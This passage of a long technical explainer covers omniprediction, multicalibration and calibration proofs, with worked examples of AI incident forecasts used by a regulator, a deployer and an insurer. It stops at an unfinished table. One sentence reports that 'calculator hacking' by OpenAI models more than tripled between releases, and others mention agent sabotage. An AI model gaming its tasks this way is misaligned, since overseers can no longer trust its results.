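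The proof shows that, across all the cases with forecast v, a single constant action does almost as well as any benchmark rule.

1. Average the rule's actions over the cases with an incident, and separately over the cases without one. Pretend that the rule takes only these two average actions. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of an average is never more than the average of the function, so this change can't increase a convex loss. (No real user could act this way, because the outcome is unknown at the time.)
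2. Because the covariance is at most α, both averages are close to the rule's overall average action. For each outcome, the gap multiplied by the probability of that outcome is at most α. If the loss changes by at most B times the change in the action, using the overall average instead adds at most αB for each outcome, or 2αB in total.
3. The rule now takes the same action in every case. An incident happens in a share v of these cases, so the best constant action is the best response to v. A user who best-responds to the forecast therefore does at least as well.

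Averaging over all forecast values gives an omnipredictor with ε = 2αB.

The second step fails for the uniform 6% forecast. Suppose the regulator can choose any share of the full safeguards, and the benchmark rule gives full safeguards to agents and none to chat assistants. Agents account for 50 of the 60 expected incidents, so the rule's average action is 0.83 in cases with an incident, 0.48 in cases without one, and 0.50 overall. Replacing the first two averages with 0.50 raises the regulator's loss from 0.70 to 1.10 per deployment. Even the best constant action, full safeguards for every deployment, has a loss of 1.00, which is 0.30 more than the rule's. If the lab instead forecasts 2% for chat assistants and 10% for agents, the rule takes the same action in every case with the same forecast, so the replacement doesn't change the loss.

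A forecast that is multicalibrated for a short list of rules also competes with weighted sums of those rules, because covariances add. The error grows in proportion to the total weight. A developer can also obtain a guarantee for a single group, such as the deployments that one insurer covers, by including benchmark rules restricted to that group. The bound on the error grows as the group shrinks. For actions between −1 and 1 and a group containing 1% of cases, it is 200 times larger.

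### The proof from simulated outcomes

The 2023 proof by Gopalan, Hu and colleagues compares the real world with a simulated one. The simulated world contains the same deployments, but each deployment's outcome, ỹ, is drawn at random, with the probability of an incident equal to that deployment's forecast.

The proof also uses a measure of how much an incident adds to the loss of a user who has already acted. For an action t, let ∂ℓ(t) = ℓ(1, t) − ℓ(0, t), the loss with an incident minus the loss without one. This is 0 for a regulator that has bought full safeguards, whose loss is 1 either way, and 20 for a regulator with no safeguards. If the true probability is p* and the forecast is p, moving from simulated to real outcomes changes the expected loss from action t by (p* − p) × ∂ℓ(t).

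With losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the proof has three steps.

1. **Replace real outcomes with simulated ones for the user who follows the forecast.** This user's action k(p(x)) depends only on the forecast, so errors that cancel among cases with the same forecast don't matter. The change in loss is therefore at most the calibration error, the average gap between the forecast and the observed rate at each forecast value.
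2. **Compare the user with the benchmark rule in the simulated world.** There the forecast is the true probability, so the best response is at least as good as any rule.
3. **Return to real outcomes for the benchmark rule.** The change in the rule's loss is the average of (y − p(x)) × ∂ℓ(c(x)), which is a multiaccuracy error.

Putting these together,

E[ℓ(y, k(p(x)))] ≤ E[ℓ(ỹ, k(p(x)))] + calibration error
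≤ E[ℓ(ỹ, c(x))] + calibration error
≤ E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + calibration error + multiaccuracy error

A user who follows the forecast therefore does worse than the best benchmark rule by at most the sum of the two errors. The table shows the steps of the proof for the regulator and the deployer, using the uniform 6% forecast and the benchmark rule of acting on agents only.

| Expected loss per deployment | Regulator | Deployer |
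|---|---|---|
| Following the forecast, real outcomes | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Following the forecast, simulated outcomes | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Acting on agents only, simulated outcomes | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Acting on agents only, real outcomes | 0.70 | 1.25 |

The first two rows are equal because the forecast is calibrated. The benchmark rule does much better with real outcomes than with simulated ones because the simulation has too many incidents among the unprotected chat assistants. For the regulator, the difference is 0.40, the multiaccuracy error of 0.02 multiplied by the cost of an incident, 20. The proof therefore shows that the regulator can lose at most 0.40 by following the forecast, and here it loses 0.30.

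The multiaccuracy condition applies to ∂ℓ(c(x)), not to the rule c(x). For yes-or-no rules the difference is small, because ∂ℓ(c(x)) takes only two values and is a weighted sum of the rule and a constant. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues show that if the calibration error and the multiaccuracy error for such rules are both at most α, the forecast is an omnipredictor with ε = 4α for every bounded loss, convex or not. For graded rules, a developer may have to check many more groups.

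### What multicalibration adds

In the modified example, where some chat assistants are riskier than others, the forecasts of 1% and 11% have no calibration error and no multiaccuracy error. They should therefore serve every user at least as well as the rule "act on agents only", and they do. For example, the regulator safeguards the 500 deployments at 11% and expects 5 incidents among the rest, for a total cost of 600, compared with 700 under the rule.

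The regulator could still do better. Among the deployments with a 1% forecast, it could safeguard only the 50 agents, at a cost of 50, and avoid incidents that would cost 100. If it also safeguarded every deployment with an 11% forecast, its total cost would be 550. This strategy uses one rule for low forecasts and another for high ones, and ordinary omniprediction doesn't guarantee a result as good.

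*Swap omniprediction* is a stronger guarantee that lets the rival rule, and even the loss function, change with the forecast value. This would suit a regulator that faces heavier penalties for incidents in deployments rated as high-risk. Casacuberta and colleagues credit Gopalan, Kim and Reingold with proving that multicalibration is both necessary and sufficient for swap omniprediction. A weaker condition is enough for a user whose costs don't change with the forecast.

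### Two rounds of boosting

*Boosting* builds a good predictor from many small corrections. To find what to correct, the developer uses a *weak learner*, an algorithm that searches the benchmark class for a group or rule that correlates with the forecast's current errors. The weak learner doesn't have to find the best one. If some rule in the class classifies 70% of cases correctly, for example, finding one that classifies 51% correctly may be enough.

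In the original example, where every chat assistant has a 2% risk, the developer starts from the uniform 6% forecast.

In the first round, the weak learner returns the group of agents, which have incidents in 10% of cases but a forecast of 6%. The developer raises their forecast by 4 points. In the second round, the weak learner returns chat assistants, which have incidents in 2% of cases, and the developer lowers their forecast by 4 points. The next search finds no group with an error, and the forecast is calibrated, so training stops.

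| | Forecast for chat assistants | Forecast for agents | Mean squared distance from the truth | Regulator's loss | Deployer's loss | Insurer's premiums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6% | 6% | 0.0016 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| After round one | 6% | 10% | 0.0008 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 8,000 |
| After round two | 2% | 10% | 0 | 700 | 1,250 | 6,000 |

The deployer benefits from round one, but the regulator benefits only from round two. If the insurer wants its premiums to match expected claims of 6,000, it is worse off after round one, because that round corrects only one of two errors that offset each other. A developer who stops early may therefore publish a forecast that is less accurate on average across the cases taken together, even though it is closer to the truth in some cases and no further from it in any.

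The algorithm in the 2023 paper makes smaller corrections of a fixed size σ. Each time, the weak learner returns a rule c whose correlation with the errors is at least σ, and the developer adds σc(x) to the forecast. This reduces the mean squared distance from p* by at least 2σ² − σ² = σ². The distance starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below zero, so there are at most 1/σ² corrections. The developer doesn't need to know p*, because a rule has the same expected correlation with y − p(x) as with p*(x) − p(x).

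When groups overlap, correcting their averages can leave the forecast miscalibrated. The developer then replaces each forecast with the incident rate observed among the cases that received it. This also brings the forecast closer to p*, but it may make the group averages wrong again, so the algorithm alternates between the two corrections until both errors are small.

Requiring calibrated multiaccuracy instead of multicalibration saves a lot of computation. In the bounds that Gopalan, Hu and colleagues compare, the number of searches grows as 1/σ² for calibrated multiaccuracy and as 1/(α²σ⁴) for multicalibration. If α and σ are both 0.1, the bounds are 100 and one million searches, ignoring constants. Both are upper limits from the best algorithms known at the time, so the real gap may be smaller.

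Standard software can do much of this training. Logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights produces a forecast whose multiaccuracy error is no larger than the penalty rate. A small experiment in the 2023 paper, run on artificial data, alternated linear regression with a standard recalibration method in fewer than 100 lines of Python. For each of the common losses tested, the resulting predictor did about as well as the best linear predictor fitted to that loss, and sometimes better.

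A single weighted score with one recalibration at the end isn't always enough. Suppose deployments have two yes-or-no features, A and B, and all four combinations are equally common. The risk is 0 with neither feature, 100% with A alone, 50% with B alone, and 0 with both. Adding B therefore raises the risk when A is absent and lowers it when A is present. A weighted score must move in the same direction in both cases, even after any increasing transformation. In this example, only a forecast close to the true probabilities is both calibrated and multiaccurate, and the score can't produce one.

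The 2021 algorithm achieves full multicalibration by dividing the cases into cells and giving each cell its observed incident rate. When the weak learner finds a rule that still correlates with the outcome inside a cell, the algorithm splits the cell in two. When there are too many cells, it merges those with similar rates. For the 1,000 deployments, a single split between agents and chat assistants would be enough.

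### Training as a game

Boosting repairs the forecast's errors whether or not any user would notice them. Another approach treats training as a two-player game. One player looks for the loss function and benchmark rule for which the current forecast does worst, and the other changes the forecast in response.

In a simplified game on the 1,000 deployments, the regulator and the deployer are the only users. At the uniform 6%, the regulator's scaled shortfall against the rule "act on agents only" is 0.015 and the deployer's is 0.01, so the first player picks the regulator. The second player lowers the forecast for chat assistants to 4%, below the regulator's threshold of 5%. The first player then picks the deployer, and the second raises the forecast for agents to 9%, above the deployer's threshold of 8%. Both users now make the best decisions the context allows, and the game ends. The forecasts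 of 4% and 9% are still wrong for both groups, and imply 65 incidents when 60 are expected. If the game included users with every possible threshold, the first player would keep finding shortfalls until the forecasts reached 2% and 10%.

*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) uses a more general game in which cases arrive one at a time. The forecaster keeps a running total of the error on each of many tests, and chooses each new forecast to push all the totals towards zero, whatever outcomes follow. With this technique, known as Blackwell approachability, omniprediction needs almost as little data as training for a single loss.

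Part of the saving comes from a weaker form of calibration. Full calibration requires the forecast to be right at each value, so errors of opposite sign at 5.1% and 5.2% both count. The *proper calibration* that Okoroafor and colleagues define requires only that the average forecast be about right among all cases above any given cut-off, and among all cases below it, so errors at neighbouring values can cancel.

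This is enough because a user who best-responds takes more precautions as the forecast rises, which reduces the additional cost of an incident. For the regulator, that cost is 20 at forecasts up to 5% and zero above that, which is a single downward step. For any user, it stays level or falls as the forecast rises, so it is a mixture of such steps. A forecast that passes the test at every cut-off therefore satisfies the first step of the simulation proof.

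The game produces a long series of predictors, and a standard way to turn them into one is to choose among them at random. The efficient predictor from Okoroafor and colleagues is also randomised. If a lab used such a predictor and made a new random draw for each query, an insurer and a regulator could receive different probabilities for the same deployment. The lab could avoid this by making one draw per deployment and recording it.

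### An omnipredictor with the wrong average

Omniprediction doesn't justify treating the average of a lab's forecasts as the expected rate of harm because, as mentioned earlier, an omnipredictor's average can be wrong by 25 percentage points. If the forecasts for 1,000 deployments average 6%, for example, an insurer can't rely on omniprediction to set its reserves for 60 incidents.

The proof by Casacuberta and colleagues, from October 2026, relies on the fact that moving a forecast towards the truth never hurts a user who best-responds to it. To see why, let h(q) be the user's lowest possible expected loss when the true probability is q. For each fixed action, expected loss is a straight line in q, and h(q) follows the lowest of these lines, so it is a concave curve. A user who acts on a forecast v stays on the line that touches the curve at v. If the true probability is p*, their expected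 loss is the height of that line at p*:

h(v) + (p* − v)h′(v)

As v moves towards p*, this height falls or stays the same. Any predictor that lies between an omnipredictor and p* in every case is therefore an omnipredictor too, a property called "betweenness".

Correcting only an omnipredictor's overestimates of p*, or only its underestimates, leaves errors that all point the same way and so can't cancel. If the corrected kind is the one with the smaller total error, the average prediction will be off by at least half the omnipredictor's original average distance from p*.

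An omnipredictor's average forecast can differ from the actual incident rate. In the simplest example, each deployment has several yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally common, and an incident happens exactly when the number of features present is odd. Each benchmark rule uses only one feature. No single feature correlates with the outcome, so a constant forecast of 50% is perfectly multicalibrated and is therefore an omnipredictor with no error for all convex, Lipschitz losses. Raising the forecast to 100% wherever an incident will happen, and leaving it at 50% elsewhere, produces another omnipredictor, but its average forecast is 75%, while only 50% of deployments have an incident.

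The reverse change would be worse for the insurer. If the forecast falls to zero for deployments that will have no incident and stays at 50% for the rest, it averages 25%. On 1,000 deployments, an insurer charging 100 times the forecast would collect 25,000 and pay claims of 50,000. Yet the forecast's Brier score is 0.125, half that of the constant 50% forecast, with which the insurer would break even.

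These forecasts are artificial because constructing them requires already knowing the hidden pattern. Boosting wouldn't normally produce them either, since it would correct the overall average as long as the developer included all cases as one of the groups. The result matters more when a lab promises only omniprediction. It may also matter for future training methods. Casacuberta and colleagues suggest that most current algorithms may be less efficient than they could be because they are designed to achieve more than omniprediction requires. A more efficient algorithm designed only for omniprediction could also lose the correct average.

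Many of these algorithms aim for a stronger condition, *loss outcome indistinguishability* (loss OI), which the 2023 paper introduced. It concerns how much a user saves by following the forecast instead of a benchmark rule. A forecast satisfies loss OI with error α if, for every loss and rule in the chosen classes, the expected saving with simulated outcomes is within α of the expected saving with real ones. A user can then work out the saving from the forecasts alone, before any incidents happen. The uniform 6% forecast fails this test. With simulated outcomes, the regulator saves 0.10 per deployment by following the forecast instead of acting on agents only, but with real outcomes it loses 0.30.

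Unlike omniprediction, loss OI requires a form of calibrated multiaccuracy. The proof uses a *neutral action*, one whose loss is the same whether or not an incident happens. For the regulator, buying full safeguards is neutral. Suppose the benchmark class includes the rule "always safeguard". Its loss is the same with real and simulated outcomes, so if the saving from following the forecast instead of this rule matches to within α, the loss from following the forecast must too, which is the calibration condition. The saving compared with any other rule in the class also matches to within α, so that rule's own loss must match to within 2α, which is the multiaccuracy condition.

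If the class also includes the rule "never safeguard", the average forecast must then also be nearly right. Under that rule, the regulator's loss is 20 times the number of incidents. When this loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, its average is the incident rate with real outcomes and the average forecast with simulated ones. These can differ by at most 2α, so a loss OI error (α) of 0.005 would keep the average forecast within one percentage point of the true rate.

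## Which loss functions the guarantee covers

When the outcome is yes or no and future cases resemble past ones, an omnipredictor can serve almost any user. If future cases differ from past ones, some users lose the guarantee. Users with a hard cut-off, such as the regulator and the deployer, are most at risk of losing it.

### Where the 2021 theorem stops

Gopalan and colleagues' theorem covers convex, Lipschitz losses, including the squared, logistic and exponential losses. They also constructed an example in which a perfectly multicalibrated forecast fails users whose losses fall outside that class.

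It uses the same odd-or-even pattern as the omnipredictor with the wrong average. In the AI version, each deployment has some combination of three permissions, all eight combinations are equally common, and an incident happens exactly when the number of permissions is even. The benchmark rules are weighted sums of the permissions, and a constant forecast of 50% is again perfectly multicalibrated.

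A user who follows the constant forecast makes the same choice every time and errs in 50% of cases. Expecting an incident whenever a deployment has at least two permissions would reduce the error rate to 25%, because this rule is wrong only for deployments with none or all three.

The better rule compares a weighted sum, here the number of permissions, with a threshold. Multicalibration for a set of rules therefore doesn't guarantee that the forecast does as well as thresholded versions of those rules, even for absolute loss, which is convex and Lipschitz. A non-convex loss causes the same problem. If the loss depends only on whether the action is above a cut-off, the loss function itself applies the threshold, so a plain weighted sum beats the forecast. Replacing the jump in the loss with a smooth S-shaped curve reduces the forecast's disadvantage but doesn't eliminate it.

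A developer can fix this by also checking the forecast's average on the thresholded rules. Deployments with at least two permissions have an incident rate of 75%. Raising their forecast to 75% and lowering the others to 25% reduces the user's error rate to 25%. Okoroafor and colleagues work out how many such checks are enough. With their method, evenly spaced thresholds on each benchmark rule are enough for Lipschitz losses, but proper losses require every possible threshold.

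### Serving every cut-off

The regulator can make two kinds of mistake. If it buys safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, it wastes 1. If it goes without them and an incident happens, it loses 20 when safeguards would have cost 1, so it loses 19 more than it needed to. Dividing both losses by 20 gives 0.05 and 0.95. The deployer's losses from the same mistakes are 2 and 23, or 0.08 and 0.92 after dividing by 25. In general, a *threshold loss* with cut-off θ is θ for an unnecessary precaution and 1 − θ for a missed incident.

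Every proper loss is a weighted mixture of threshold losses, and the weights show how much each cut-off matters to the user. The Brier score weights all cut-offs equally. Log loss gives cut-off θ a weight of 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is 4 at 50%, about 21 at 5% and about 1,000 at 0.1%. The regulator's loss puts all its weight on the 5% cut-off.

Gibbs and Tibshirani use this mixture to reduce the problem to individual cut-offs. A user's shortfall against a rival forecaster is the weighted sum of the shortfalls at each cut-off. For a proper loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the weights add up to at most 2, so a forecast that falls short by at most ε at every cut-off falls short by at most 2ε for any such loss. Conversely, a guarantee for all bounded proper losses covers every cut-off, because each threshold loss is itself proper. The one technical condition is that a user who is indifferent at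 exactly the cut-off must do what they would do just below it, as the regulator does at 5%.

Okoroafor and colleagues show that a developer can train an omnipredictor for all bounded losses of *bounded variation* if the cases are independent draws from one stable population and the benchmark class is simple enough to learn from data. A loss has bounded variation if it rises and falls by a limited total amount as the action goes from 0 to 1. These losses include all bounded convex, Lipschitz and proper losses, as well as the fine that jumps from zero to its full amount, which is neither convex nor Lipschitz.

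The best rules for users with different cut-offs can conflict, and the forecaster can use past outcomes to resolve the conflict. Suppose the best rule for the deployer puts some deployments above 8%, while the best rule for the regulator puts the same deployments below 5%, so no forecast can agree with both. In the method of Gibbs and Tibshirani, the forecaster checks how often such deployments had incidents. If the rate was 6%, a forecast of 6% leads the regulator to act and the deployer not to, which is right for each on average. This works only if the rate stays about the same.

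### When cases arrive in a sequence

Now suppose that the next case need not resemble earlier ones. For each case, the forecaster sees the context, publishes a probability and then learns the outcome, which it can use to improve its next forecast. *Regret* is a user's total loss after T cases minus what their total loss would have been with the best benchmark forecaster. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per case shrinks towards zero.

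In October 2026, Liu and colleagues proved that no forecaster can achieve this for all bounded proper losses. Even with only two benchmarks, for every forecaster there is a sequence of T cases and a proper loss between 0 and 1 for which its expected regret is at least T/12, an average shortfall of at least 0.083 per case, however long the sequence.

In the proof, each context is a number x. One benchmark forecasts x and the other forecasts x + 0.25. A fair coin decides each outcome, so nobody can predict it, but the contexts depend on earlier outcomes. The first x is the midpoint of the interval from 1/3 to 5/12. The interval shrinks to its lower half after an incident and to its upper half otherwise, and the next x is the midpoint of what remains. The table shows how this might begin.

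| Case | First benchmark (x) | Second benchmark (x + 0.25) | Outcome | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3750 | 0.6250 | Incident | 0.3333 to 0.3750 |
| 2 | 0.3542 | 0.6042 | No incident | 0.3542 to 0.3750 |
| 3 | 0.3646 | 0.6146 | Incident | 0.3542 to 0.3646 |

A user with a cut-off of 0.36 would have made no mistakes by following the first benchmark, which was above 0.36 before both incidents and below it before the case without one. A user with a cut-off of 0.61 would have made no mistakes by following the second benchmark. Each benchmark has a perfect record at some cut-off, however the coin lands and however many cases follow. Neither can predict the outcomes, so the perfect record depends on choosing the cut-off after they are known.

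If x were the only benchmark, the forecaster could copy it and have the same perfect record, but it can't copy both benchmarks. A forecast of 50% or more leads the user with the lower cut-off to take a precaution, which results in a loss of at least 1/3 if no incident follows. A forecast below 50% leads the user with the higher cut-off to do nothing, which results in a loss of at least 1/3 if an incident follows. In either case, the outcome that produces the loss happens half the time, and a second coin toss decides which of the two users counts. The expected loss is therefore at least 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 per case, while the matching benchmark has zero loss.

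Users who spread their weight over many cut-offs are easier to serve, because one lucky cut-off matters little to them. A proper loss is Lipschitz in the forecast when no cut-off has more than a limited weight. A broader class, the *mixable* losses, lets the weight grow near 0 and 1, as it does for log loss. Formally, a loss ℓ is mixable if, for some β > 0, a user can replace any random forecast P with a single forecast p such that, for both outcomes y,

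exp(−βℓ(p, y)) ≥ E[exp(−βℓ(P, y))]

The largest possible β is 2 for the Brier score and 1 for log loss, and a larger β means a smaller regret bound. The regulator's loss isn't mixable. If P is equally likely to be 4% or 6%, any single replacement has to fall on one side of 5%, and its loss under one of the outcomes will be higher than mixability allows.

The table only compares how fast regret grows for different classes, because the shortfalls leave out constants and logarithmic factors, except in the last row.

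| Losses that one forecaster serves | Regret after T cases | Average shortfall, 1,000 cases | Average shortfall, 1 million cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finite list of mixable proper losses | Constant | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| All mixable proper losses | T^(1/3) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| A finite list of bounded losses | √T | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| All Lipschitz losses, proper or not | √T | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| All bounded proper losses | At least T/12 | At least 0.083 | At least 0.083 |

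Liu and colleagues give a single algorithm that achieves every rate in the table apart from the last, which is a lower bound. They also show that the T^(1/3) rate is nearly the best possible, even for Lipschitz proper losses. The proof uses two benchmarks, one that forecasts slightly too high and one that forecasts slightly too low. Over any stretch of cases, one of them does better by chance, and a loss chosen afterwards can give more weight to the stretches where a particular benchmark did better.

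### Action rules and rival forecasters

Whether the impossibility result affects the regulator depends on what the regulator compares the forecast with. The regulator might ask whether it would have done better with a fixed rule, such as "safeguard agents and leave chat assistants alone". The guarantee covers this comparison even when cases arrive in a sequence, because the rule specifies an action directly and a cut-off chosen later can't turn it into a different rule. The guarantee also covers rules that specify a share of the full safeguards, because the regulator's loss is Lipschitz in that share.

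Suppose a rival company publishes its own probabilities, and the regulator asks whether it should have acted whenever the rival's forecast was above the regulator's cut-off. Each cut-off turns the rival's forecasts into a different rule for when to act. If the lab knows in advance that its users have cut-offs of 5% and 8%, it can put the two corresponding losses on a finite list, and regret grows only as √T. But if legislators choose the cut-off after the cases have occurred, the lab can't promise in advance that its forecast will do nearly as well as the rival's.

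A tiny change in the cut-off can matter here, even though it barely changes the regulator's costs. If many of the rival's forecasts fall between 5% and 5.05%, raising the cut-off from 5% to 5.05% would remove safeguards from all of those cases.

The bound for a finite list grows slowly as more cut-offs are listed in advance. It grows with the square root of the logarithm of the product of the number of rivals and the number of losses. With ten rivals, going from two cut-offs to 1,000, one for every tenth of a percentage point, raises the bound by only about 75%.

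Rounding the benchmarks' forecasts also helps. Liu and colleagues note that the method of Okoroafor and colleagues works for all bounded proper losses if the benchmarks can give only a limited number of different forecasts. They consider this restriction unnatural, but it seems reasonable for published risk figures, which people usually round. If the benchmarks in the impossibility proof rounded to three decimal places, the halving would stop after six or seven cases.

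### Are AI deployments a stable population?

The omniprediction literature doesn't establish which setting fits AI deployments, and there are good reasons for both. Assuming a stable population is reasonable for ordinary chat traffic with one model over a few weeks, because there are many conversations, most have little effect on each other, and this week's are similar to last week's.

It is a poor model across releases. In OpenAI's data, the rate of calculator hacking more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It is also a poor model of misuse, because attackers look for whatever the current safeguards miss.

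The sequence setting allows for all of this. One part of the impossibility proof resembles real behaviour, because x moves down after an incident and up otherwise, much as a company may tighten an agent's permissions after an incident and relax them after a quiet period. But the contexts in the proof also get ever closer to a single cut-off, and it is hard to see why real deployments would do that.

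The sequence setting also requires the forecaster to receive each outcome before making its next forecast, but a company may discover sabotage months later or never. And a forecaster that updates after every case is no longer a single predictor that a lab trains once and publishes.

For chat within one release, a lab could reasonably aim to serve users with any cut-off. For agents and misuse, promising less would be safer. The lab could ask users for their cut-offs in advance, or compare its forecasts only with rivals' rounded forecasts.

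### Weaker forms of calibration

Researchers have recently studied what users can still rely on when a forecast is only roughly calibrated. They mostly consider users who act on the forecast without looking at the context. The uniform 6% forecast therefore passes all the tests below, even though it doesn't distinguish agents from chat assistants.

Ordinary calibration error is hard to measure. If forecasts can take any value, each value may occur only once, and no finite sample is enough to estimate the error. *Smooth calibration* avoids this by letting errors at neighbouring forecasts offset each other. The smooth calibration error is the largest value of

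E[w(p(x))(y − p(x))]

over weight functions w that lie between −1 and 1 and never change by more than the forecast does. An auditor can estimate it efficiently from data, and it roughly measures how far the forecasts would have to move to become calibrated.

*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that a forecast with almost no smooth calibration error can still badly mislead a user with a hard cut-off. In the example of 1,000 deployments, suppose the lab forecasts 6.1% for chat assistants, whose true risk is 2%, and 5.9% for agents, whose true risk is 10%. Both forecasts are wrong by 4.1 percentage points, in opposite directions, so the ordinary calibration error is 0.041. But the forecasts are so close together that the smooth calibration error is only about 0.00004.

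A user who can pay 1.2 for safeguards against an incident that costs 20 has a 6% cut-off. This user safeguards the chat assistants but not the agents, for an expected total cost of 1,600, compared with 1,200 if they had ignored the forecast.

The user can reduce their expected cost by adding random noise to the forecast before acting. With noise of up to one percentage point in either direction, they safeguard about 55% of the chat assistants and 45% of the agents, and the expected cost falls to 1,240. The noise in effect spreads the user's single cut-off over a range, which makes their average loss Lipschitz in the forecast.

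Earlier work had shown that, with the right amount of noise, a user does nearly as well as with the closest calibrated forecast. The gap is at most about the square root of the smooth calibration error. The 2026 paper extends the comparison to nearby forecasts that aren't calibrated, provided they include noise too. A regulator that used noise would treat identical deployments differently at random, and companies might well object.

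Another approach measures how much a user could reduce their loss by remapping the forecast before acting, for example by treating every 6% as 3%. If the forecast is perfectly calibrated, remapping cannot reduce the loss at all. The *calibration decision loss* is the largest reduction that any remapping could give any user with a bounded proper loss. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that no finite sample is enough to estimate it in general. This is true even if only Lipschitz remappings are allowed, because a Lipschitz remapping can cross a user's cut-off any number of times.

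An auditor can estimate the saving from remappings that keep the forecasts in the same order, since these cross each cut-off at most once. That saving is at most twice the *interval calibration error*, the largest average error over all cases with forecasts in any one interval. A forecast with a small interval calibration error therefore leaves users little to gain from any order-preserving correction. Checking that this error is small is essentially the same test as the proper calibration of Okoroafor and colleagues.

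If a forecast fails, a standard recalibration method called pool adjacent violators can find a single remapping that does about as well as the best order-preserving one for every proper loss. It merges neighbouring forecasts whenever the higher one has the lower incident rate. Here it would merge 5.9% and 6.1% into 6%, which would reduce the cost for the user with the 6% cut-off from 1,600 to 1,200. No order-preserving remapping can do better, because the lab ranked the two groups the wrong way round. Reversing the order would reduce the cost to 800.

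## Insurers and other users who need more than one probability

One probability per case is enough in the examples so far, because the insurer pays the same 100 for every claim and each user's total loss is a sum over separate cases. But real claims vary in size and can arrive together, and some users can't choose an action for one deployment without knowing about the others.

### When the outcome is an amount

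An insurer can't set a premium for losses caused by AI from the probability of a claim alone, because the size of the loss varies so much. A chatbot's false statement cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) attributes both to AI systems confidently generating false content. That seems a poor description of a copyright dispute, but false statements alone have led to claims as large as the $110 million a solar company is seeking from Google.

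In an example from the 2021 paper by Gopalan and colleagues, the outcome is an amount between 0 and 1, which could represent the damage from an incident as a share of some maximum. With probability 0.4 there is no damage, and otherwise the damage is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 1. The best single forecast for squared loss is the mean, 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 (the paper's figure of 0.45 is a misprint). For absolute loss, the best forecast is the median, 0.83.

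A user with squared loss who received the median would have an expected loss of 0.28 instead of 0.20. A user with absolute loss who received the mean would have 0.43 instead of 0.38. Neither user could calculate the number they need from the one they received. For example, if the damage were always exactly 0.54, the mean would be unchanged, but the median would also be 0.54.

Some users need a different statistic each time their costs change. Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues (2024), in *Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions*, describe a retailer who must decide how much to stock before knowing the demand, at a wholesale price that varies from day to day. A company buying insurance has the same problem. Suppose each unit of cover costs c, and the company bears any damage y above its cover t. Its loss is

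ct + max(y − t, 0)

The best t is the amount that the damage exceeds with probability c. In the 2021 example, the company should buy cover of 0.9 at a price of 0.3, cover of 0.83 at a price of 0.5, and no cover at a price above 0.6. To serve this company at every price, a forecast has to describe most of the distribution of damage.

### Publishing several statistics

In omniprediction for regression, the forecast for each case is a list of statistics. Each statistic is the average of a function of the outcome, such as the mean damage or the probability that the damage exceeds 0.9. Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues call a list *sufficient* for a class of losses if it determines a nearly optimal action for every loss in the class.

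The table shows roughly how long the list must be, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here "convex" and "Lipschitz" describe how the loss changes with the outcome, not with the action.

| Losses | Statistics needed for error ε | With ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 1 (the mean) | 1 |
| All convex, Lipschitz losses | ε^(−2/3) | 22 |
| All Lipschitz losses | 1/ε | 100 |

The last row corresponds to the 2021 paper's method, which divides the range of outcomes into narrow buckets and forecasts the probability of each.

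The training conditions are still calibration and multiaccuracy, but calibration now applies to whole lists of statistics. If each statistic can take ten values, two statistics allow 100 forecasts and 22 allow 10²². The algorithm's running time therefore grows exponentially with the number of statistics, so going from 100 statistics to 22 greatly reduces it.

*Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (Lu, Roth and Shi, 2025) reduces the data needed by not requiring full calibration. Its forecasts need to be right on average only among the cases in which a given user takes a given action, and among the subset of those in which a benchmark rule recommends a particular action. When the forecast concerns a single amount, earlier bounds on the number of cases needed grew exponentially as the permitted error shrank. The new bound grows only polynomially,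 and the losses don't have to be convex.

An incident can also do several kinds of damage, such as physical damage, lost data and legal costs. With d kinds, the error bound for general Lipschitz losses shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(d+2)), where T is the number of cases. Halving the bound takes 8 times as much data with one kind of damage, 32 times with three, and about 4,000 times with ten.

An insurer that pays a fixed share of each kind of damage has a linear loss, so it needs only the d averages, and its error shrinks as 1/√T. A deductible, a policy limit or risk aversion makes the loss non-linear, and the averages are then no longer enough.

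Another option is to sort incidents into a few categories, such as none, minor, serious and catastrophic. This is multiclass omniprediction, and two papers from 2026 study how much data it needs. The binary method, which builds every proper loss from simpler ones, doesn't extend directly to more than two categories. In *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction*, Hu, Tian and Yang (2026) give another method, which needs about ε^−(k+1) cases for k categories and an error of ε. With four categories and an error of 0.1, that is about 100,000 cases, ignoring constants. They also point out that for any method that goes through calibration and multiaccuracy, the number of cases needed must grow exponentially with k.

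*Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives a better bound for a narrower problem, in which the benchmark rules are weighted sums of a case's features and the losses are smooth. Two or three categories need about ε^(−2) cases, the same rate as for a single loss. With k ≥ 4 categories, ε^(−(k−1)) cases are enough, or about 1,000 in the same example. Nobody knows whether four or more categories need more than ε^(−2). The forecast can be computed from only k − 1 weighted scores per case, but the paper doesn't provide a fast general algorithm for finding those scores.

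A lab could therefore reasonably try to forecast a few severity categories for ordinary incidents, but forecasting exact amounts for many kinds of damage looks infeasible.

### The same forecasts, very different totals

Even a perfect forecast of severity for each policy leaves out how the policies' losses are related. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a 6% chance of a claim of 100 within the year. It collects 6,000 in premiums, equal to its expected claims. It also needs capital to survive a bad year, and how much it needs depends on whether the claims arrive together.

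| How failures are related | Chance of a claim on each policy | Claims at the 99th percentile | Average claims in the worst 1% of years |
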